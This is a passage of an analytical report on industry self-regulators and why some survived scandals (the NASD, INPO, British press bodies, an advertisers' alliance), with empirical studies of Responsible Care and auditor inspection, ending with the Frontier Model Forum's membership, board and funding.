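It is unclear how much the Premier League's opposition delayed the law. More than two years passed between the fan-led review and the first bill. During that time the league argued for a lighter regulator or none, but Britain also had three prime ministers in 2022. The general election then added another seven months.

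## Scandals that did not lead to a statutory takeover

Before they lost power, the auditors' scheme, the City's self-regulators, the LIBOR committee, British Columbia's Real Estate Council and the English football leagues were all funded by their industries, which held many or all of the seats on their boards. Critics had often pointed out the weaknesses years earlier. Self-regulators that survived a scandal may have had the same features, so these features may not explain why the others were taken over.

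A list of takeovers alone can be misleading, as some invented figures show. Suppose 20 self-regulators suffer a scandal and the state takes over nine of them. The industry controlled the board at 18 of the 20, including all nine that were taken over, so a body with such a board had only an even chance of being replaced. A list of just the nine takeovers would make industry control of the board look like the cause. Suppose also that members could cut off funding at six of the nine bodies taken over, but at only one survivor. Six of the seven bodies with this weakness were then replaced, against three of the other 13. Members' control of funding is therefore the better predictor, although a third of the takeovers happened without it.

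American stockbrokers, American nuclear operators and British newspapers all went through scandals and still have self-regulators. A group of advertisers lost its industry forum in 2024 because of a lawsuit, and no regulator replaced it.

### Stockbrokers and the missing eighths

In the early 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, regulated brokers and also owned Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market. Customers there traded with dealers called market makers, who quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is a cost to anyone who buys a share and later sells it. The average Nasdaq stock had 11 market makers, so competition should have kept spreads narrow.

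Dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded stocks and found almost no odd eighths in 70 of them, including Apple. A dealer would quote $20 1/4 or $20 1/2, but hardly ever $20 3/8. The spread in these stocks was therefore at least 25 cents. At that spread, someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would have lost $250, compared with $125 at a spread of an eighth. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which suggested that the dealers might be tacitly colluding.

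On May 26 and 27, 1994, newspapers reported the finding that NASDAQ market makers avoided odd-eighth quotes. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths on May 27, and Apple's dealers did so on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together, and that average spreads in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen fell by nearly 50%. Such a sudden drop after press coverage suggests that trading costs had not been keeping spreads wide.

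Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that wide spreads could last without collusion. Many brokers sent their orders to a preferred dealer, who matched the best price on the market even when a rival was quoting it. A dealer who narrowed the spread would therefore win few extra orders and earn less on each.

But the dealers also put pressure on one another. The SEC, whose staff reviewed thousands of hours of traders' taped calls, found that dealers followed a convention under which anyone whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote prices only in even eighths of a dollar. Those who broke the convention got harassing telephone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. One trader said he had given in as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted".

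The dealers also behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what they had to offer the public. They quoted the same stocks there in odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found a formal agreement among all the dealers, but the pressure and the Instinet quotes are hard to explain by preferred dealers alone.

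The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 members of its trading committee discussed the "ethic" against narrowing spreads and decided that a trade association should deal with it. In 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo to management describing the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. The NASD did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz's findings became public, it issued denials and paid for research meant to discredit the findings. Its agreement with one outside economist allowed it to block publication by paying $1,000.

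The NASD's ownership of Nasdaq helps explain this. The NASD treated wide spreads as a commercial problem, because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. Market makers dominated the committees that ran the NASD, and its staff needed a committee of brokers to approve any disciplinary case. The staff meanwhile pursued firms that made heavy use of a system for filling small orders automatically, a practice that market makers disliked.

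Much like the self-regulators that lost their role, the NASD had an industry-controlled board and a conflict of interest, and it had ignored warnings. The SEC censured it in August 1996. Without admitting or denying the findings, the NASD accepted changes that covered most of what a takeover might have altered.

| What a takeover might have changed | What the NASD agreed to or had begun |
|---|---|
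| Control of the board | A majority from outside the industry, and separate subsidiaries for regulation and for Nasdaq |
| Who starts a disciplinary case | Committees of brokers lose their veto |
| Who judges the case | A professional hearing officer presides, though industry members keep a majority on each panel |
| How easily the regulator can detect misconduct | A record of every order from receipt to execution |
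| Spending on enforcement | $25 million, plus a commitment of $75 million over five years, on top of 1995 levels |
| Conduct rules | An explicit ban on dealers coordinating quotes or retaliating against competitors |

The NASD had begun some of the changes itself, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman, which it appointed in November 1994 after the SEC had opened its inquiry. It still needed the SEC to approve a rule change before it could pass powers to the new subsidiaries, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) allowed this only temporarily.

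The SEC could also regulate the dealers directly, so it did not have to rely on the NASD to write a rule that the NASD's largest members disliked. In 1995 the SEC proposed requiring dealers to show the public the better prices they offered on systems such as Instinet, and it adopted such a rule in 1996.

Until 1975 the SEC could generally only end a self-regulator's registration or write rules of its own, and it rarely took action against one. Congress then gave it intermediate penalties, which it used four times between 1980 and 1992 against exchanges and clearing bodies. London's Securities and Investments Board lacked such penalties. The NASD case suggests that this mattered, because with them the SEC could force a large reform without threatening to close the NASD.

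A takeover would also have been a huge job, because there were about 8,500 brokerage firms and more than 530,600 registered representatives (SEC, 1996). The SEC had its own reasons to prefer reform, because it had supervised the NASD for over half a century and admitted that it shared responsibility for preventing this conduct. Investors had another way to punish the firms, through lawsuits that the dealers agreed to settle for about $1 billion.

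The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it formed FINRA by merging with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. A year later Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage for years without finding the fraud. But the SEC was a poor candidate to take over their work because it had missed the fraud despite detailed tips, and FINRA again kept its role.

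### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter government rules. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a board made up mainly of their chief executives.

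The plants already had a statutory regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. The state therefore had less to take over, which makes INPO a weaker counterexample than the NASD. But INPO shows how a self-regulator can get results from firms that the state also inspects.

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked at the time. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. INPO passed useful lessons to the other plants without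 naming the site.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

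The utilities also insured their plants through a company they jointly owned, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which had access to INPO's grades and charged the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and in practice it risked losing its cover. The insurance link gave INPO a way around one limit of ordinary self-regulators, which can punish only firms that mind being expelled.

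*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), based on well over 100 interviews, explains why the chief executives put up with this. Before Three Mile Island, Rees writes, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, each depended on the worst one, because another accident anywhere could turn the public and lawmakers against all of them. Tirole's model of collective reputation describes the same dependence, but in that model it gives each firm less reason to be careful, whereas Rees shows the firms responding by watching one another. His interviewees had some reason to praise a system they belonged to, and the history of the Peach Bottom plant reflects less well on it.

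Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. The company's president sent the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, that set out the history (Austin 1988). INPO found declining performance in December 1984. It rated the plant 5 a year later and 4 in October 1986. INPO's staff warned the chief executive in person and in writing, and Pate met him privately. The NRC was also unhappy, and its chairman met the chief executive in November 1986, but the plant kept running.

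On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). People interviewed by the company described operators playing video games, having rubber-band fights and, on one occasion, all sleeping at once. The NRC (1988) told Congress that shift supervisors and operations managers had known.

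The National Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate gave a different account in his own letter. He said that six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, reported the operators to the NRC after failing to get managers to act. Pate had no obvious reason to play down INPO's part, and the dates fit his account. INPO had identified the plant's decline 27 months before the shutdown order, but its warnings and low grades did not get the problem fixed.

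INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. The company blamed the operators, but INPO and a panel of people from other utilities insisted that senior management was at fault. In October 1987 the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were raising problems when he had just reorganised. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's directors, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it on January 29 and resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

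The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, a tiny part of which was its share of a record $1.25 million fine. The company had retrained the operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO's authority rested partly on the NRC's power to close a plant. GAO found that the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years but had let others with similar problems run. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The industry's safety record improved greatly after 1980, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO because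 the NRC was also putting pressure on the plants.

INPO still keeps its grades private within the industry, which makes it easier for plants to be frank but prevents the public from checking the grades. INPO now shares more with the NRC. Its president, Robert Willard, said at a March 2026 conference that INPO had not been very open with the regulator 13 years earlier, and that it now follows plants continuously instead of every couple of years (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). The NRC is considering lighter inspections because plants have performed well for so long. If it cuts inspections too far, INPO could be left with good information but without enough regulatory pressure to make plants act on it, as it was at Peach Bottom before the NRC's order.

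### British newspapers and the royal charter

British newspapers have had a self-regulator since 1953, when publishers set up what became the Press Council. A royal commission had asked for one four years earlier, but publishers acted only when Parliament was considering a bill to create one. In 1990 a committee under the lawyer David Calcutt found the Press Council ineffective and recommended replacing it with a Press Complaints Commission (PCC) and, if that failed, with a statutory tribunal. The PCC opened in January 1991. Calcutt reviewed it in 1993, concluded that it had failed and recommended the tribunal. The government did not create one, so publishers had reason to doubt the next threat of statutory regulation.

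The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) handled complaints under a code that editors wrote. It could make newspapers publish its critical rulings, but it could not fine them or demand documents. Publishers could leave, and the owner of the Daily Express did in January 2011.

The PCC ended after a scandal over phone hacking at the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid. Journalists at the paper and investigators working for it listened to other people's voicemail, often by guessing a PIN the owner had never changed. The paper's royal editor and a private investigator went to prison for this in 2007, and the publisher blamed a single rogue reporter. The PCC asked the paper some questions but did not interview its former editor, Andy Coulson, because he had resigned. In 2009, after The Guardian reported that the hacking had been widespread, the PCC said it had found no new evidence that the paper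 had misled it.

On July 4, 2011, The Guardian reported that the News of the World had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The publisher closed the newspaper within a week. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report, and Prime Minister David Cameron appointed a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to lead an inquiry.

In November 2012, Leveson recommended that the publishers set up a new self-regulator instead of a statutory regulator. It would have no serving editors on its board, and it could investigate, impose fines of up to £1 million and offer a cheap way to settle legal claims. A separate body, created by law, would check every few years that it met these standards. This was a form of supervised self-regulation, but unlike the SEC, the supervisor would not approve individual rules or penalties.

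Cameron objected on the day of publication that even this would write press regulation into law. Labour and his coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, wanted the law. In March 2013 the parties compromised by agreeing to set up the checking body through a royal charter, a document that the monarch issues on ministers' advice. Parliament required a two-thirds vote of each House to change the charter, so that no government could easily use it against newspapers.

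Joining a recognised self-regulator remained voluntary, but Parliament passed a financial incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. In English courts the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 would generally have made a publisher outside a recognised body pay the other side's costs even if the publisher won. For example, if a politician sued a newspaper for libel and lost after each side had spent £150,000, the newspaper would normally get most of its money back. Under section 40, a newspaper outside a recognised body would have had to pay both sides' costs, £300,000 in total, unless the court thought that unfair.

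A minister had to bring section 40 into force, and none did before Parliament repealed it in 2024. Most national newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which publishers set up in September 2014 to replace the PCC. IPSO did not apply for recognition. It can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it imposed no fines in its first ten years. The Guardian and the Financial Times stayed out and handle complaints themselves. A smaller body, Impress, won recognition in 2016, but its members are mostly small and local publishers.

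Press freedom is much of the reason the phone-hacking scandal did not lead to a statutory regulator. Ministers could use a regulator with power over newspapers to punish their critics, an objection that doesn't apply to regulating auditors or estate agents. Campaigners for the hacking victims accepted this objection enough to support the royal charter instead of direct state control.

The publishers' influence probably mattered too. Nearly all of them opposed the charter system, and the politicians who would have had to impose it depended on newspapers for coverage. Leveson had concluded that the parties had grown too close to the press. Ministers' fear of bad headlines is hard to separate from principle, since the same ministers could also sincerely defend press freedom. The hacking victims, like the football supporters, had a well-organised campaign, Hacked Off. But the Premier League also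 faced a lower league that wanted a regulator, and the largest newspapers had no such opponent in their industry.

Phone hacking was also already a crime. The police had failed to pursue the evidence they held, so politicians could treat the scandal partly as a failure of policing. Coulson went to prison in 2014. The charter may also have eased the pressure by letting Parliament show that it had acted. That would fit the experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation, although those experiments concerned pollution.

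### Advertisers and the antitrust suit

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media did little or no enforcement, and it closed without a scandal over it. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association for large companies that buy advertising, founded the alliance in 2019 because the companies did not want their advertisements to appear beside terrorist videos or similar material. The alliance wrote shared definitions of harmful content that advertisers, agencies and social media platforms could all use. Members decided for themselves where to spend their money, so the alliance was an industry forum rather than a self-regulator.

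Many advertisers stopped buying space on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In July 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, of organising boycotts that broke competition law. On August 6, X sued the federation and several of its members in Texas. Two days later, before any court had ruled on the claim, the federation told its members that it was closing the alliance. It denied breaking the law but said that the case had drained its limited resources.

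American antitrust law lets a company refuse to buy advertising for almost any reason, but an agreement among competitors to refuse together can be illegal. A successful claimant can recover three times its losses and collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. For example, if a site showed that a boycott cost it $20 million, it could claim $60 million from a single participating advertiser that had spent only $1 million a year there. Even a 1% chance of losing would give that advertiser an expected cost of $600,000 before legal fees, which is large relative to the benefit of a shared list of definitions.

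X argued that the companies had acted together through the alliance, while the federation argued that each had chosen independently. The question is hard to settle with such a forum because its standards are useful only if many members apply them, and many members applying them at once can look like an agreement.

The NASD's dealers had also faced antitrust claims for acting together, but the NASD had a role in federal law and a supervisor that approved its rules. Thomas cites this protection as one reason for firms to want a body like FINRA. The alliance had nothing similar, and its members could leave without penalty.

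Nobody replaced the alliance. The politicians who had taken most interest in it wanted it gone, and the constitutional right to free speech would have made it difficult for an American agency to decide which lawful content was unfit for advertising. Advertisers went back to setting their own standards and hiring private firms to check where their advertisements appeared.

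## What large-sample studies show before and after a takeover

Brokers and nuclear operators in the United States and newspapers in Britain kept their self-regulators after serious scandals, but American auditors lost theirs. Individual cases cannot show how often a scandal leads to new rules, or whether firms behave better once the state intervenes. Economists and accounting researchers have tried to measure both, using records that cover thousands of firms or go back two centuries.

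### Whether scandals lead to new rules

In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) compiled 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations from 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. They searched old newspapers, legal records and histories, and counted an event as a scandal only if it harmed outsiders such as shareholders and caused a public outcry. They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict a new regulation, controlling for the country's wealth, inflation and earlier regulations.

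Scandals made new regulation slightly more likely. Hail and colleagues report that three years with at least one scandal each raised the chance of a new regulation by 6 percent compared with three scandal-free years. Their method implies that they mean percentage points, on a background rate of a new regulation in about one year in five.

The link in the other direction was stronger, with past regulation raising the chance of a new scandal by 12 on the same scale. Regulators may have failed to enforce the rules, or firms may have moved their misconduct to areas the rules did not cover. A new rule can also turn accepted conduct into an offence. American companies had treated bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until Congress banned them in 1977. The SEC brought eight cases in the next ten years and more than 50 within twenty. The data cannot separate these explanations,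 and a better regulator would also find more misconduct, so a rise in reported misconduct after a takeover would be ambiguous.

All the takeovers in the case histories happened in developed economies after 1970. In the data from 1970 onwards, scandals do not predict regulation. Over the whole period, they predict it in emerging markets but not in developed ones. This conflicts with the case histories, in which lawmakers plainly reacted to Enron and to LIBOR. One explanation is that scandals became too common for the test to work. Between 1970 and 2015, Britain had only six years without one, and Japan had eight. If nearly every year has a scandal, years with a new law are about as likely to have one as years without.

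The dataset's definition of regulation also covers far more than takeovers. The year with the most new regulations was 2005, with 51, when the European Union made listed companies adopt international accounting standards. Hail and colleagues include self-regulation where they can, such as the founding of the American auditors' professional association. A country that responded to a scandal by setting up an industry body would therefore look the same in the data as a country that abolished its industry body.

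### Responsible Care and pollution

Economists have measured Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of practice, more often than any other self-regulatory programme. American chemical makers adopted it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership.

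The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. A firm could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

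King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this changed what members did. They used the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products.

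Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as expected of firms with a reputation to protect. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join. A firm with a poor record has the most to gain from membership, because it makes the firm look like the others. The models of self-regulation described earlier mostly leave out this incentive because they take a body's membership as given.

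After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' attention to firms outside it. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The association could therefore cite a real improvement, although its members had contributed less than their share.

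The result is weaker than it first looks. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record in other years, the gap between members and non-members in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier.

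Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticise the data that King and Lenox used to estimate changes in plant size. Plants reported their output relative to the year before, but a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own study accounts for the fact that firms choose whether to join. If dirtier firms sign up, a simple comparison mixes the programme's effect with the kind of firm it attracts. The usual solution is to find something that pushes a firm towards joining but has no direct effect on the plant in question, and the study uses conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, although the pressure in New Jersey has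 no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana.

The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by an average of 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests, and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in a few. Neither version found an improvement, but the estimated size of the harm depends heavily on the sample and the method.

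The method would also fail if Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on the assumption that this doesn't happen, but companies do share know-how among their plants.

The pollution results fit the economic models fairly well. Responsible Care had almost no penalty for shirking, so members could gain by it, as in the example of ten firms. King and Lenox contrast it with INPO, the nuclear operators' self-regulator, which had fewer members and the backing of a state regulator that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

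### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%.

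They again needed a factor that pushed firms to join without otherwise affecting the outcome. Federal law already required plants to cut certain hazardous air pollutants, so a firm that emitted mostly those could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The technology for removing them from exhaust air has little to do with guarding machinery or controlling tank pressure.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give the rates behind the estimate. The middle column covers accidents that involved breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes, or chemical process failures such as leaks and explosions.

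| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All accidents | Code-related or process accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at non-members' plants | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Recorded at members' plants | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Estimated for members' plants | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Estimated for the same plants without membership | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |

Members' plants had more accidents than the others. The claimed benefit depends on an estimate that, without the programme, members' plants would have had about three times as many accidents as they did. That is possible, since members may run more dangerous processes. But the last row gives 6.70 code-related and process accidents and only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the first group is a subset of the second. At least one of the two estimates must be far off.

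The main result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the customary 5%, probably because the data include only 304 accidents in nearly 24,000 plant-years. A simpler method, which pairs each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, puts the benefit at 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The smaller estimate seems safer to rely on, although it assumes that the pairing accounted for how dangerous each plant was. The economists estimate that even this smaller benefit would be worth about $180 million a year.

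If membership did improve safety while pollution got no better, the reason is probably that firms bear more of the harm from accidents than from pollution. An explosion kills the firm's own workers, stops production and raises its insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying closer attention, and Responsible Care gave them reasons to do so, since chief executives signed the yearly reports and leading firms pressed weaker ones at regional meetings. Cutting pollution tends to require new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to state regulation, because the law largely determines which improvements are profitable.

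This qualifies the models' conclusion that a body without penalties will achieve little. Those models concern fraud and neglect that profit the firm. Where better conduct already serves a firm's interests, a body with no power to punish can still help by drawing managers' attention to it.

The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that either the programme mainly helped its early members or the rest of the industry caught up.

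### Outside certification

In 1992 campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested the programme by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which members had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced visits by industry peers, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could or would supply the information.

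In June 2002 the association decided to require certification by an independent body. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct part in helping the programme achieve its promise. He listed several features of effective self-regulation, including impartial checks (often by third parties), an outside threat and a forum for changing the rules.

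Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants when certification became compulsory. Using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, they measured an effect close to zero and found no significant difference between the two groups.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, did the same for emissions at 821 plants over the same years and also found no discernible effect. In their 2014 conference paper, Li and her co-authors had cited an unpublished version of this study to argue that certification reduced pollution, but the published version does not support that claim.

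Both studies compare the years before and after 2005, but firms knew from 2002 that certification was coming. If they made improvements before 2005, the comparison would understate the effect of certification. Serious accidents are also rare enough that the studies could fail to detect a modest benefit.

A simpler explanation is that the certifiers were checking the wrong thing. They certified a firm's management system, and the programme's codes had never set limits on pollution. An independent inspector of such a system can confirm that a company has procedures and reviews them, while its emissions stay the same. The American auditors' peer reviews also judged systems and had a similar weakness.

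This result does not contradict Van Koten's model, in which the outside verifier can also punish the self-regulator. Certification gave Responsible Care an independent check without giving anyone outside the industry the power to punish it.

### Whether state inspectors did better than peer reviewers

Auditing offers the clearest comparison between a self-regulator and its replacement, because both produced written assessments of the same kind of firm. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, tested whether peer reviews were credible by tracking whether audit firms gained or lost clients after their reviews came out. Firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones.

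So the companies that hired auditors behaved as though the reviews were informative. This doesn't prove that the reviews were accurate. Clients may have seen a weak firm's faults for themselves and would have left even without a report.

This result is also hard to reconcile with the Andersen affair, unless most of the information was in the reviews of smaller firms. Peer review could help a company choose between two small local firms, but the largest firms nearly always passed, so Andersen's review told an investor in Enron nothing useful.

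Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB, the auditors' new regulator, relied on the old peer review reports to pick out weaker firms for its first round of inspections. Many firms then left the peer review programme.

The change left clients with less information about audit firms. Lennox and Pittman found no sign that firms gained or lost clients in response to the PCAOB's inspection reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act explains much of this. Criticism of a firm's quality control stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, and the published part of the report lists faults in individual audits without an overall grade, whereas the peer reviewers' overall opinions had been public.

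The inspectors may still know more than the reviewers did, since they have legal powers and do not work for a rival firm. LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (2016) describes the usual argument as a tradeoff between expertise and independence. The auditing evidence points to another tradeoff, between what a regulator can find out and what it can publish. INPO made a similar choice when it kept its grades within the nuclear industry. In Núñez Errázuriz's models, by contrast, customers discipline a self-regulator only if its members' failures become known.

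The main purpose of the takeover was to improve audits, not to give clients better information. To test whether it had done so, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so he compared auditors the inspectors could reach with those they could not.

Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of managers smoothing or inflating profits. The evidence from the accounts matters more, because auditors can issue more warnings just to protect themselves. Countries that barred the inspectors may differ in other ways from those that admitted them, but Lamoreaux also compared the same auditors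 before and after inspection became possible.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used share prices to study the effect of inspections. Inspections began at different times for different audit firms and clients, which helps to separate their effect from everything else that happened after Enron. A company's share price reacted more strongly to earnings announcements once its auditor came under the new regime, as if investors trusted the figures more.

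These two results support the takeover, but neither compares state inspection directly with peer review. Lamoreaux compares American inspection with no American inspection. In the share-price study, the "before" period includes the years just after Enron and WorldCom had badly damaged confidence in auditors, so investors' trust was already low. Peer review with legal powers and secure funding, as the Public Oversight Board had requested, might also have raised their trust, but Congress never tried it, so there is no data on its effect.

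### The chance that a particular body will be taken over

None of these studies shows how likely a given self-regulator is to lose its role. Hail and colleagues count laws by country and year, so they record nothing about the bodies that might have been replaced. The research on Responsible Care measures what members did in a programme that has kept its role. The auditing research begins with one takeover that had already happened.

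An estimate would need a list of self-regulators, including obscure ones and those that faded away, and a yearly record of whether each had suffered a scandal, who controlled its money, what powers the state held over it and whether it survived. The failures would be easy to find because inquiries and statutes describe them. Survivors that drew little attention would be much harder to find, and leaving them out would make takeovers look more common than they are.

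Even a complete list of cases might be too short to show what makes a takeover more likely. Suppose a researcher follows 50 self-regulators for 20 years, and each has on average a 2% chance of takeover in any year. The researcher should expect about 20 takeovers. If members control the funding at half of the bodies, and this doubles the risk, about 13 of the takeovers would fall in that half and seven in the other. But 20 tosses of a fair coin produce 13 or more heads about 13% of the time, so the researcher could not confidently rule out luck, even though the risk had doubled.

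Scandals, control of funding, the strength of the state's threat and a change of government often coincide, as they did in London in 1997, so working out how much each one contributed would take many more than 20 takeovers.

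## The Frontier Model Forum and the companies' voluntary commitments

Responsible Care had almost no penalties, but it committed every member of one trade association to the same list of practices. Frontier AI developers have a looser arrangement. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes advice and passes information between members, while the companies have made their main safety promises separately, to governments.

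### Members, board and money

The forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6), the tax status that American trade associations use. The forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good safety practice, supporting research, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The forum concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the forum has had the same six members since.

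To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the forum's *Membership* page. The forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can qualify without having the best one. The company must also publicly acknowledge that such models are risky, publish guidelines for managing the risks, support outside evaluations, and have review processes that could delay or stop a release. It must take part in the forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. The forum has published no procedure for checking that members still meet these conditions, or for expelling one that does not.

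Each member company has a seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows that in 2025 four of the six directors ran policy or public affairs work for their companies. In the founding announcement of July 2023 (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*), the companies also promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds. The forum repeated the promise in a 2024 version of its *Our mission* page but has since removed it. American auditors at least paid for a Public Oversight Board of outsiders.

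Members' fees fund the forum. Its revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about $500,000 a member. The Public Oversight Board had a larger budget, even with a cap.

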